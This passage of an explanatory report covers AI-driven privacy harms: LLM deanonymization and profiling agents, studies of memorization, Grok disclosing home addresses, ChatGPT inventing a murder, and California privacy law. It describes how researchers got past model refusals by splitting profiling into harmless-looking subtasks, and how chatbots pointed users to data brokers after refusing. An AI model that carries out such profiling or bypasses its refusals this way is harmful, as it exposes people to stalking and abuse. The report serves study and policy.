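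The tasks encouraged models to make things up, since nobody can describe an unseen apartment without inventing details. The share of unsupported claims ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. Some unsupported claims happened to be true, so the study does not show that 42% of what chatbots say about their users is false. The more serious risk is that a guess ends up in a stored profile, where a later reader can't distinguish it from something the user said. In a small pilot with two invented users, the five models that added guesses fastest later removed at most 5% of them. The models were instructed to preserve earlier entries, which probably explains part of the low removal rate.

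### Why one person's consent or deletion changes little

The Melbourne driver would gain little by refusing to let anyone train on their comments, just as Mary's premiums rose whether or not she joined the smoking study. Even if every driver in the city refused, a model could still learn to associate hook turns with Melbourne from the published road rules. Ogbogu (2026) argues in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* that ordinary data about other people can support sensitive inferences about anyone. He adds that rights to correct or delete data assume that somebody can find the record. He proposes auditing what a model can infer as well as what a company stores.

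His argument is strongest for the knowledge in the weights. An inference also needs some information about the person, and deleting that information can help. If the driver deletes the comment before anyone copies it, nobody can put it in a prompt. But deletion can come too late, as with the military document that a second site had copied. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues studied came from a large archive that other people had compiled and shared.

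Other people can also supply the information. Joan's sister might ask a forum how to support someone through fertility treatment, or a colleague might describe Joan's absences to a chatbot and ask what they mean. In either case, Joan would have written nothing. Mireshghallah and Li classed the victims of attribute inference as bystanders and found that research has mostly neglected them. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, fewer than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks through AI agents.

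People who keep their writing out of training data can even make a model's guesses about them worse. When Zaman and Garimella's model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or the United Kingdom in 113 of 124 cases. Zaman and Garimella attribute such errors to mostly Western training data. If Pakistani programmers withheld their writing, future models would be trained on even less evidence that fluent English and technical skill are common in Pakistan. Withholding it might keep their own posts from being memorized, but models could still misdescribe them.

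### What rewriting can hide

People can anonymize their text before publishing it, but standard tools mask only names, places, dates and numbers, and would leave "hook turn" unchanged. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested one of Microsoft's commercial tools on 426 of the Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% after masking.

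Their own method uses a model's skill at inference as a defense. One model guesses the writer's attributes and explains which clues it used, and a second rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues. The two models then repeat these steps. With GPT-4 in both roles, inference accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. In a separate test on synthetic comments, people found the rewritten texts much easier to read than the masked ones.

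Some of the remaining 41.6% is luck. Sex accounts for about a quarter of the labels in the full Reddit dataset, so guessing it at random would get about 13% of all the labels right. The rest comes from clues that are hard to remove without changing the subject. For example, someone who writes about shades of lipstick still seems likely to be a woman after every direct reference to her sex is removed. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer 46.1% of the locations labeled only by country, but just 1.3% of those labeled by city.

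Small word choices can also reveal personal details. *AgentStealth* (2025) describes a rewrite that changed "husband" to "partner", which still revealed that the writer was in a relationship. In *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), a model inferred from the phrase "uni days" that the writer had a bachelor's degree.

Rewriting a text to anonymize it usually protects one person, although many texts describe several. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated anonymization methods on 675 court judgments and online texts that mention 1,712 people. It measured protection as the share of personal details that a model could no longer infer. Even when a method masked more than 90% of the identifying passages, protection could be as low as 33%. Methods that concentrated on one person, such as the author of a post, left the other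 people in the text considerably more exposed.

Rewriting the complaint without Biscuit and the Tuesday run would have helped "slowhound" a good deal, because it would have removed the clues that tie it to Joan's name. The complaint would still have had to identify the clinic, since she was warning other patients about it, and from that a model could infer that she was probably a woman in her thirties or forties living nearby.

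## Can a model turn scattered posts into a named profile?

A model's guesses about "slowhound", such as her sex, age and town, fit thousands of people. To expose Joan, somebody has to compare that description with pages about named people and decide who fits. This used to take a skilled investigator hours, which kept most pseudonymous accounts in practical obscurity.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can identify a person by name from their posts. Identifying anonymous strangers would have been unethical, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their own pages on the professional networking site LinkedIn. A model summarized what each user's posts revealed. The researchers removed names, web addresses and account handles from the summaries but kept details such as employers, interests and colleagues' names. They then gave each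 summary to an agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was.

The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. *Precision* is the share of its answers that were right, here 226 of 251, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of people it could have named that it named correctly, here 226 of 338, or 67%. An attacker who accepts only the most confident answers raises precision and lowers recall. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

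The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. Many of the career posts contained only general talk about software jobs once the identifying details were gone.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent on the open web relies on a commercial search engine, which makes it hard to tell how much the language model contributes. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed collection of accounts in four stages.

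In the *extract* stage, a model reads someone's posts and writes a short profile of what they reveal. This works on ordinary prose, whereas the Netflix attack needed structured ratings. In the *search* stage, another model converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Embeddings are quick to compare, so a computer can pick the 100 closest accounts from tens of thousands. In the *reason* stage, a language model reads this shortlist and chooses the best candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. In the *calibrate* stage, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards matches below a cutoff.

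In Joan's case, the first stage would pick out a greyhound called Biscuit, a Tuesday run and a town. The second would find people whose pages mention greyhounds or running there. The third would match the dog's name to the one in the charity's caption.

In the largest cross-site test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Joan's manager would be doing the same if he knew her name and looked for what she writes elsewhere.

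| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method is a weak baseline because it was designed for film ratings, and here it had to work from lists of job titles, skills and cities. The second row is a better comparison. Adding the reason stage doubled recall at 90% precision and increased it tenfold at 99%, so the stage mainly helped identify which matches were certain.

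The accounts of two database engineers in Leeds would have almost identical embeddings, but a model that reads both profiles can distinguish them by graduation year, say 2009 and 2015, and check the year against LinkedIn. At 99% precision, the system linked about 445 of the 987 people to the right account and made four or five mistakes.

The system did far worse with film fans. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users and treated each one's posts in the main film forum as one account and their posts in five smaller film forums as another. Using only the users' opinions about films, the system matched 2.8% of them at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts. Among the few who had mentioned ten or more films in both, the system matched 17% at 99% precision. Whether someone can be matched seems to depend more on what they repeat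 across accounts than on how much they write.

In a third test, the researchers split people's Reddit histories into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and let the system use every topic. It matched about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision.

Searching a larger pool of accounts offers people only a little protection. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% when the system searched 1,000 accounts to 55% when it searched 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would fall to 45% with a million accounts.

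### The scientists Anthropic interviewed

All these users had made their identities easy to check. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave researchers a more realistic case by publishing 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, 125 of them with scientists. It had redacted some details that might identify people.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists seemed to describe work they had published, and had an agent search the web for the publications. The agent was very confident about seven of the interviews, and Li accepted six after comparing each with the publication by hand. Some of the six scientists had described a thesis, which has a single author, so the match identified them by name. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

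Naming these scientists could hurt them, because some had admitted doubts about their own technical skills and others had criticized colleagues. Li reported the problem to Anthropic a day after the release. The company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is a reasonable answer if people understood what they were agreeing to. However, the interviewer's script for another group in the project, the general workforce, included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

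Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 identifications to be correct.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the dataset doesn't say who the participants were. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to reduce the uncertainty by repeating the search on all 1,250 interviews. Their agent singled out an individual in 72. They kept a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, and 42 of the 72 passed. A second method added one more, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4% of the dataset. Even a name that comes up in every run could be wrong, since an agent can repeat the same mistake.

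In one small test where the correct answer was known, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*) gave an agent ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names and email addresses masked. From 30 conversations that touched on private matters, the agent correctly named one member of a group of at most 12. It did so by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events in the person's career, though no single remark identified the person.

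### From a name to a file

Profiling can also start with a known name. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer or university. It searches the web, filters what it finds, extracts facts and uses them to plan the next search. They first tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and checked every fact by hand.

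With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts each, all correct. The humans took 18 minutes and the Gemini agent 21, so its advantage was in volume and cost. A version using OpenAI's GPT-4o took five minutes and found 70 facts with similar accuracy, but it refused to profile nine of the 30 people. The Gemini agent's files contained about seven false statements each on average, and a stranger reading one would not know which statements were false.

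Computer scientists have unusually full public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of its findings. Three-quarters of the volunteers found information that others had published without their consent. All of them said the information was out of their control.

One volunteer had a public account for sharing hobbies. Its posts showed the volunteer in cafes near work in one city, in another city at weekends, and at expensive restaurants in both. By combining the posts, the agent worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post. The volunteer confirmed all three.

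Chen and colleagues also studied how people feel about such profiles. They analyzed comments on a social media post about an AI search tool that had compiled information on students, and found a widespread sense of helplessness. They chose the post because it drew more than 2,000 comments, so the commenters were probably more upset than most people. A survey of 60 people gives better evidence. Respondents rated a profile that an agent pieced together from several sources as a worse invasion of privacy than facts inferred from a single source, and both as worse than facts anyone could look up. But they disagreed about whether investigating public information is itself an invasion, with answers ranging from not at all to severe. They objected to the profile but could not agree that any step in making it was wrong, which is also the difficulty in Joan's complaint against her manager.

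Du and colleagues also started from pseudonymous accounts, as Lermen and colleagues had. They ran AutoProfiler, their system of four agents, on the posts of 250 very active Reddit users, and it inferred an average of 86 facts about each. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier such as a name. The researchers then entered the inferred details of the ten users who looked easiest to identify into LinkedIn's search filters, which left fewer than five candidates for each. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single person, whose other details also matched. AutoProfiler's profile of that user included their marital status and a past family trauma.

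Two of the researchers checked a sample of the inferred facts and accepted every one in which AutoProfiler had high confidence. However, they were judging from the same posts, and the users never confirmed the facts. Du and colleagues also found that people who discussed sensitive matters tended to give away fewer identifying details, while people who gave away more identifying details tended to discuss fewer sensitive matters. Many users seem to protect themselves sensibly within a single account, but linking accounts removes that protection.

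### Models from the second half of 2026

The systems above mostly ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Wen and Li tested newer ones on 822 people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit under their real identities. They collected facts about each person from web pages the person had linked to. A language model then wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, hinting at these facts without giving names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones.

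The five strongest set-ups each named between 47% and 48% of the people. An attacker could use the models' own confidence ratings to decide which answers to trust. For the six best set-ups with web search, precision was between 18% and 45% over all answers, but between 89% and 97% for the confident ones. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time, but even the best searcher found the right person for only 53% of interviews. Recognizing someone is now easier than finding them, and people are safest when no search brings up a page that matches them. On average, the models confidently named 51% of professors and 6% of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are easy to look up together, whereas many actors share each film credit. Some models could name people without searching, which raises the question of what training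 contributes.

These figures are too high for the general public. Everyone in the test had a public presence, and Wen and Li wrote the interviews from pages that a search could find.

Two other recent papers suggest that people reveal themselves even in short or routine text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 50.2% of peer reviews for ICML, a machine learning conference. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) studied services that hide a chatbot user's identity from the company running the model. A company with a user's older conversations could recognize at least one anonymous conversation for about 50–75% of users in a set of programming chats, and for up to about 10% in a set of general ones. The test allowed the system to wrongly match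 10% of people it had no record of, so a company could not safely treat a single match as proof.

### How much of this would carry over to Joan?

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn have little reason to hide, and they probably write more freely about their jobs than "slowhound" would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this inflates recall. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for ordinary profiles, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more mistakes with them.

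Even if they are right about that, precision would fall. Suppose the agent faced 338 users who were more guarded and made the same 25 mistakes, but named only 23 correctly, a tenth as many as before. Its precision would drop from 90% to 48%. An attacker could raise the cutoff, but would then find even fewer people.

In most of the tests, every person also had a matching account to find. In practice, the manager does not know whether Joan has a second account, and most employees may not have one. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

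We think this estimate is much weaker than it sounds. At those rates, 90% precision requires the system to make a false guess for no more than about one in a million people who have no match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people, and a single false guess among them would have lowered the estimated precision to below 5%. The 90% figure therefore depends on the system having made no false guesses in that test. But a system that makes no errors in 5,000 cases could easily have a true error rate of 0.06%, and at that rate only about 1.5% of its matches would be right. A name found through such a broad search therefore doesn't establish who owns an account. A manager who searched for every employee's secret accounts would probably attribute some of them to the wrong people.

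The risk is greater when someone already has a reason to look. Joan's manager might know that she missed a Tuesday run and has a greyhound, and the complaint describes someone in her town. He starts with a short list of candidates, so the system only has to confirm one of them.

### Rate limits and refusals

Lermen and colleagues suggest that sites detect automated scraping, restrict bulk exports and put rate limits on access to user data, capping how many pages a visitor or program can fetch in a given time. These measures would make it harder to search a whole forum, because the attacker needs a copy of every account on it. They would not protect Joan, whose four pages fall under any reasonable limit, or posts already in public archives, where Lermen and colleagues got their Reddit comments.

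Refusals depend on the model recognizing what the user is doing. Chen and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests to profile someone when it had no web access, and none when it did. Google's Deep Research tool refused every request. When the researchers ran each stage of their own agent with an instruction to refuse privacy-invading tasks, the models almost never refused. Each stage is an ordinary task, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, that doesn't reveal the purpose. Li had also got past safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks.

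Models can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% and zero, and slightly lowered the quality of the work. In another version, the user asked the model to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. The instruction then cut Claude's linking success from 98% to 3%, but it also cut the share of tasks Claude completed properly from 99% to 45%.

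Wen and Li found that a similar instruction reduced correct identifications from 75% to 22% on a sample of 143 interviews. That drop overstates the protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under the instruction, but its searches still found the right person in 62% of cases. When models withheld a name, 58% of their answers still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to identify the person with one search.

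Changing the text before publication does not rely on the model refusing to identify people. Masking names and places, as standard tools do, reduced identifications only from 75% to 62% in the same sample. Replacing true details with false ones reduced them to 34%, but made the record false. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a rewriting method that reduced identifications while keeping 72–76% of the text's useful content. A publisher such as Anthropic could apply such methods before releasing interviews, but Joan's complaint is already online.

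Refusals will probably stop a curious colleague who types a blunt request into a commercial chatbot, but they won't stop someone who splits up the task or switches to another model. Two of the five strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's test used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, and whoever runs a downloaded model chooses its instructions.

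## Is training the cause, or the searches and questions that come after it?

If a chatbot tells Joan's manager that she is "slowhound", its developer may be to blame for training on her pages. The cause could also be the web search the chatbot ran, or the manager's own question, which might have contained part of the answer. The remedy that would help her depends on the cause.

### An experiment that nobody seems to have run in full

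A direct test would compare two models that are identical except that one was trained without any pages about a thousand people like Joan. Researchers would ask both models the same questions about those people, first with web search off and then with it on. They would also give the questions to human participants using an ordinary search engine.

Suppose that with search off, the model trained on the pages answers correctly for 30 of the thousand people, and the model not trained on them gets 20 right from names and general knowledge. The pages then account for 10 correct answers. With search on, the scores might be 603 and 600, because either model can look up most of what it doesn't retain. If human searchers got 150 right in the same time, the other 450 of the 600 would come from the model's speed and skill at reading. These invented figures show how training on someone's pages could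 make a difference when the model can't search, but almost none when it can.

The experiment would be expensive because it needs two training runs. To leave someone out of the training data, researchers would have to find every page about that person. They could avoid that search by inventing people and adding pages about half of them to a corpus. Published studies have made only parts of the comparison.

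### Models that had never seen the person's data

Inference is the easiest route to test, since researchers can ask about people the model cannot have read about. GPT-4, for example, could infer the traits of fictional Reddit users. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, ran a similar test on real voters in North Carolina, whose voter file anyone can download. One group of 400 had first registered in 2025, too late for the model to have trained on their voter records, and another 400 had registered by 2010. Given a name and a city, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the race of 81.8% of the new voters and 84.5% of those registered by 2010.

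We calculate a margin of error of about 5 points on that difference, so the test cannot rule out a modest advantage from having seen the file. But the model was at least as accurate on names that Dasanaike made up by pairing one voter's first name with another's surname. For this trait, general knowledge about names seems to account for nearly all of the model's accuracy. The test provides little evidence about facts that can't be guessed from a name, such as a phone number.

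In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used multilingual models with a public training corpus, so they could check what the models had seen. When they gave the largest model the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in the corpus, it completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

Most of these successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer. Luo and colleagues scored each prompt by the share of the answer it contained. For example, a prompt with a fax number that differs from the phone number only in the last of eleven digits scores 10/11, or 0.91. The average score was 0.85 for the phone numbers the model got right and 0.18 for the rest. When the prompt contained little of the answer, the model recovered almost nothing in any of the 32 languages. Models could also guess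 an email address from a name, whether or not the address had been in the corpus, because many addresses follow common patterns.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found much more copying. Pythia-6.9b, an open model, exactly repeated 13.6% of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses when given the text before them. Larger models and models with more training repeated more, but they also guess better, so this trend does not separate copying from guessing. Both studies used small models from earlier generations, and neither shows what a current commercial model retains.

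### What search adds

The effect of search looks far larger. Hanna Kim and colleagues (2024) studied models with web tools in *When LLMs Go Online*. Their agents collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field. The gap between 95.9% and Luo and colleagues' 1.08% is very wide, but it doesn't measure the effect of search alone, because the studies used different models, people and measures. Search is not always necessary, since Wen and Li found that some models could name people without it.

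There is also little evidence comparing agents with human searchers. Chen and colleagues' agent found about six times as many facts as human experts did in similar time, but the searches covered only 30 people, all computer scientists. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent does in minutes what "could take hours" for an investigator.

| Comparison | What it would show | Published so far |
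|---|---|---|
| Person's data in training or not, search off | What the data adds to the weights | Partly, for race and contact details |
| Person's data in training or not, search on | Whether the weights still matter when the model can look things up | No study that we know of |
| Same model, search off or on | What searching adds | Partly |
| Model with search or human with a search engine | What the model adds to ordinary searching | On a small scale |

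### Could the models have remembered who the users were?

Lermen and colleagues asked whether their system matched accounts only because the models had trained on those accounts. They suspect that most training corpora include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They also point out that results improved when the models reasoned for longer. In the test on film fans, more reasoning raised recall at 99% precision from 1.4% to 2.8%. Extra reasoning should not have helped so much if the models were only recalling identities from training.

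This is good evidence that memory is not the whole explanation, and Lermen and colleagues claim no more than that. It does not show how much memory contributes, because a model that reasons for longer may also make better use of what it remembers. In the LinkedIn test, extra reasoning helped only at the strictest cutoffs, with no gain at 90% precision.

LinkedIn was probably absent from the models' training data, but the models may still have been trained on the answers. Users' Hacker News profiles included LinkedIn addresses, which often contain the person's name. The researchers removed these addresses from the text they gave the models, but they could not remove them from any profile pages the models had been trained on. We doubt that this explains much, because models rarely retain a link from a single page and the researchers had also removed the usernames. Repeating the test on users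 who added the link after the models' training ended would settle the question.

Lermen and colleagues add that memorization would not make the privacy threat any smaller, since many platforms are in training corpora anyway. That is a fair answer for a user wondering whether to worry, but a regulator choosing between limits on training and limits on search still needs to know which one matters.

### The argument that models are not databases

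The International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, objects to rules that treat a model as a store of personal records. Its *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026) argues that weights encode probabilities, not records, that models seldom memorize personal information, and that privacy risk arises mainly when a system produces an output and somebody uses it. A phone number in a chatbot's answer may have come from the user's prompt, an uploaded document or a web search, so the answer alone does not prove that the weights contained it.

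ICLE cites tests in which recent large models continued a training passage word for word about 1–4% of the time. It also puts the rate at about 0.1% in an early extraction study by Carlini and colleagues, which confirmed 604 copied passages among more than 600,000 outputs. That figure is misleading because the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, which they had picked as likely copies, and a third of the ones they checked were copies.

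ICLE accepts that models are more likely to reproduce repeated text and contact details, and that academics, journalists and public figures are most at risk. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from earlier research in which a user told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it printed a stranger's name with phone, fax and cell numbers.

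The argument is convincing for someone as obscure as Joan, whose few pages all differ, but its weak point is its definition of memorization. ICLE counts only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying, so by that standard a model that states a person's employer in its own words has not memorized it. The audit of GPT-4o and other models found that they retained many facts about famous people, regardless of wording. ICLE concedes that verbatim copying is "neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy risk", and a chatbot that gives out someone's address exposes them whether or not the wording matches the source.

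### Where researchers have looked

Mireshghallah and Li also think that memorization gets too much attention, but they worry that researchers are neglecting worse threats, whereas ICLE worries that lawmakers will restrict models too much. Of the 1,322 privacy papers Mireshghallah and Li surveyed, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 43.6% with exposure of users' conversations to the company or to outsiders. Only 0.2%, or about three papers, dealt with aggregation of public data.

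The 92% figure includes more than studies of memorization. The conversation half covers encrypted computing and methods that keep data on users' own devices, which have little to do with what a model retains. The training half includes attempts to steal models. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers and matched a human reader on 96% of a 50-paper sample. At that error rate, it could have misplaced about 50 of the 1,322 papers, so the true number on aggregation could be several times the three it found and still be a tiny share. The survey also goes back to 2016, years before any chatbot could search the web, which explains some of the imbalance.

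Counting papers cannot show which threat does the most harm, so Mireshghallah and Li rely on examples. In one, ChatGPT's deep research tool found the name of a pet cat in a hidden comment on a web page. As far as anyone can tell, training on data about the cat's owner played no part. The tool read the page when the user asked, and it would have found nothing there if the owner had removed the comment the day before.

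They do take memorization seriously in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from 0–5% to 60–75%. This matters most for private material such as users' chats, because developers use the public web mainly in the first, much larger stage of training.

### Home addresses from Grok

In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Futurism, December 2025), Harrison Dupré describes giving xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often with only the word "address". Ten answers gave a correct current home address, seven gave an old one, four gave a work address, and about a dozen gave somebody else's details. Grok often added unrequested phone numbers and relatives' addresses, and it refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar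 requests. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) records the disclosures as an actual harm, not just a hazard.

Sherman (2026) noticed in *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker credited for at least some of the addresses. This suggests that Grok had looked them up, since weights keep no record of where a fact came from. Models sometimes invent sources, but an invented source would rarely come with a correct current address. The other chatbots' developers also train on scraped web text, so the difference between those chatbots and Grok probably comes more from their refusals than from the training data.

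The refusals gave people little protection, though, because the chatbots still said where to look. Gemini declined to give Sherman an address, but when he asked where else he could find one, it named several people-search sites and suggested county tax maps. ChatGPT described the kinds of sources he could use, then named ten data brokers when asked.

Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, offers an AI search tool that retrieves users' posts and has a model summarize them. Mireshghallah and Li report that in April 2025 people found they could bring up personal details by searching for a user's ID, and some suspected that the tool drew on private posts.

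### Search engines, brokers and models

Data brokers were selling home addresses long before chatbots existed. Sherman explains that they copy public records, link them to named people and sell the result for a few dollars or even cents, and that they rarely do any serious check on the buyer. Abusers have used these services for decades to find and sometimes kill their victims.

| Source | Cost to the person asking | Whom it covers | Typical errors | What happens if the source page goes |
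|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Free, but the user must read and connect the pages | Anyone with indexed pages | Mixes up people with the same name, though the user can check each page | The result disappears once the index updates |
| Data broker | Cents to a few dollars | People in the records it has collected | Old addresses | The broker keeps its copy unless it accepts a request to remove it |
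| Model without search | Free or a subscription | Mostly well-known people | Guesses and inventions, with no source to check | Nothing changes in the weights |
| Model with search | Free, or up to about $4 for a full profile | Anyone with public pages | Wrong person, false details among true ones | It can no longer fetch the page, but may find copies |

For finding a home address, a chatbot is little more than a convenient alternative to a data broker. The difference is greater for Joan's complaint. A broker that sells her address has no reason to know about "slowhound", and a search engine would return the forum post without connecting it to her. An agent can make that connection for the user.

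### When the page goes but the weights stay

Suppose the charity deletes Joan's photograph and its caption. The live page disappears at once, and search engines drop it when they next visit. Archives and scraped datasets may keep their copies, so a developer could still train a new model on the caption next year. Models already trained on it do not change, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a model may therefore continue to output personal data after the person has withdrawn it from the web.

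How much this matters depends on what the weights retained. One caption would leave almost no trace, so deleting Joan's page would protect her almost as well as if no model had trained on it. The weights are more likely to keep a fact that fifty news reports repeated, such as the councilor's home address. But such a fact is also hard to delete from the web, and while any copy is online, the weights add little to the danger. The weights matter most after a successful clean-up. If the councilor moves house because of threats and every newspaper removes the old address, an older model may still give it out, and hostile visitors may turn up at the new occupants' door.

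Developers cannot yet rely on unlearning to fix this. Filtering the chatbot's answers is easier, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

### A false murder with true details

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder a third, and received a 21-year sentence, Fortune (2025) reported. None of this had happened. But the answer correctly gave his hometown and the number and sex of his children, according to Euronews (2025), and Holmen thought the age gap between the boys was about right too. noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025, that OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data.

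The true details could have come from the model's weights, from a search or from luck. Suppose a model inventing a Norwegian father places him in Trondheim one time in 25, gives him three children one time in seven, and makes all three boys one time in eight. It would get all three details right about once in 1,400 inventions. Luck is therefore unlikely, but not negligible, because many people ask chatbots about themselves and only the most shocking answers reach the news. OpenAI says the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it has since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

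ICLE would not count the answer about Holmen as leaked data. It groups answers that mix real facts with false claims with inaccuracy and defamation, and it is right that the invented conviction doesn't show what the weights contain. The true details still did harm, because they made the story easier to believe. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the answer and think it was true. He couldn't have prevented the answer by deleting a page, since nobody had ever published the accusation.

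## Which laws exempt public personal data, and where do the exemptions stop?

If Joan complained to a privacy regulator about a chatbot that had exposed her, the company behind it could answer that it had used only public pages. That defense would defeat most of her complaint in some places and barely help in others. California, other US states with general privacy laws, and India exempt public data, so people there have few or no rights over it. Canada and Singapore still regulate public data and waive only the consent requirement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public data.

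### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over the personal information companies hold about them, such as the right to see it and stop its sale. It applies to businesses that are large or trade heavily in personal information. It does not cover charities, government agencies or private individuals.

Under the act, "publicly available" information is not personal information at all. TrueVault's *What is publicly available information under the CCPA* reprints the definition, which voters widened in 2020 with effect from 2023. It covers:

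- information lawfully available from federal, state or local government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available "to the general public by the consumer or from widely distributed media";
- information from a person to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

If Joan lived in California, most of her four pages would probably be exempt. She posted the "slowhound" complaint herself, on an open forum. She gave her firm her work details and told the charity about Biscuit, presumably without asking either to keep this private. The race results are less certain, because the club produced them and it is unclear whether a running club's website counts as widely distributed media.

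The last part of the definition has the oddest effects, because it may cover information that no member of the public has seen. If Joan tells a friend about her treatment without thinking to add that it is confidential, and the friend tells a company, the company can argue that the information is publicly available. A bill in the 2025–26 session proposed deleting this part (LegiScan, *CA SB435*).

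The act also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public concern, according to a bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative database. This exclusion protects journalism and public debate more than it affects Joan.

The exemption for "publicly available" data does not cover "biometric information collected by a business about a consumer without the consumer's knowledge", even when the source is public. The charity's photograph of Joan may be exempt, but a company that measures her face in it to build a face-recognition record has created biometric information. This limit matters because a face can link pages that have no name in common.

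### When an inference from public sources is personal information

In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general wrote that people's right to see their data covers conclusions a company has drawn about them internally (Bonta and Lee, 2022).

The CCPA lists inferences as a type of personal information. Under Bonta and Lee's legal opinion, an inference counts if it meets two conditions. The company must have drawn it from the kinds of information on the act's list, which includes names, property records, purchases, locations and employment. The company must also use the inference to create a profile. They explain this as predicting a salient characteristic of the person, such as "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter".

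A consumer's right to see an inference about her does not depend on whether the underlying facts came from her, a data broker or a public register. Bonta and Lee give the example of a company that draws an inference from tax rolls or vital records. The company need not show the consumer those records, but it must show her the inference, which can be personal information even when the public facts behind it are unprotected.

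They contrast this with a company that combines a customer's address with online postal data to work out a nine-digit ZIP code, delivers a parcel and deletes the code. The company does not have to disclose this inference, because it did not make it to predict or influence the customer's behavior.

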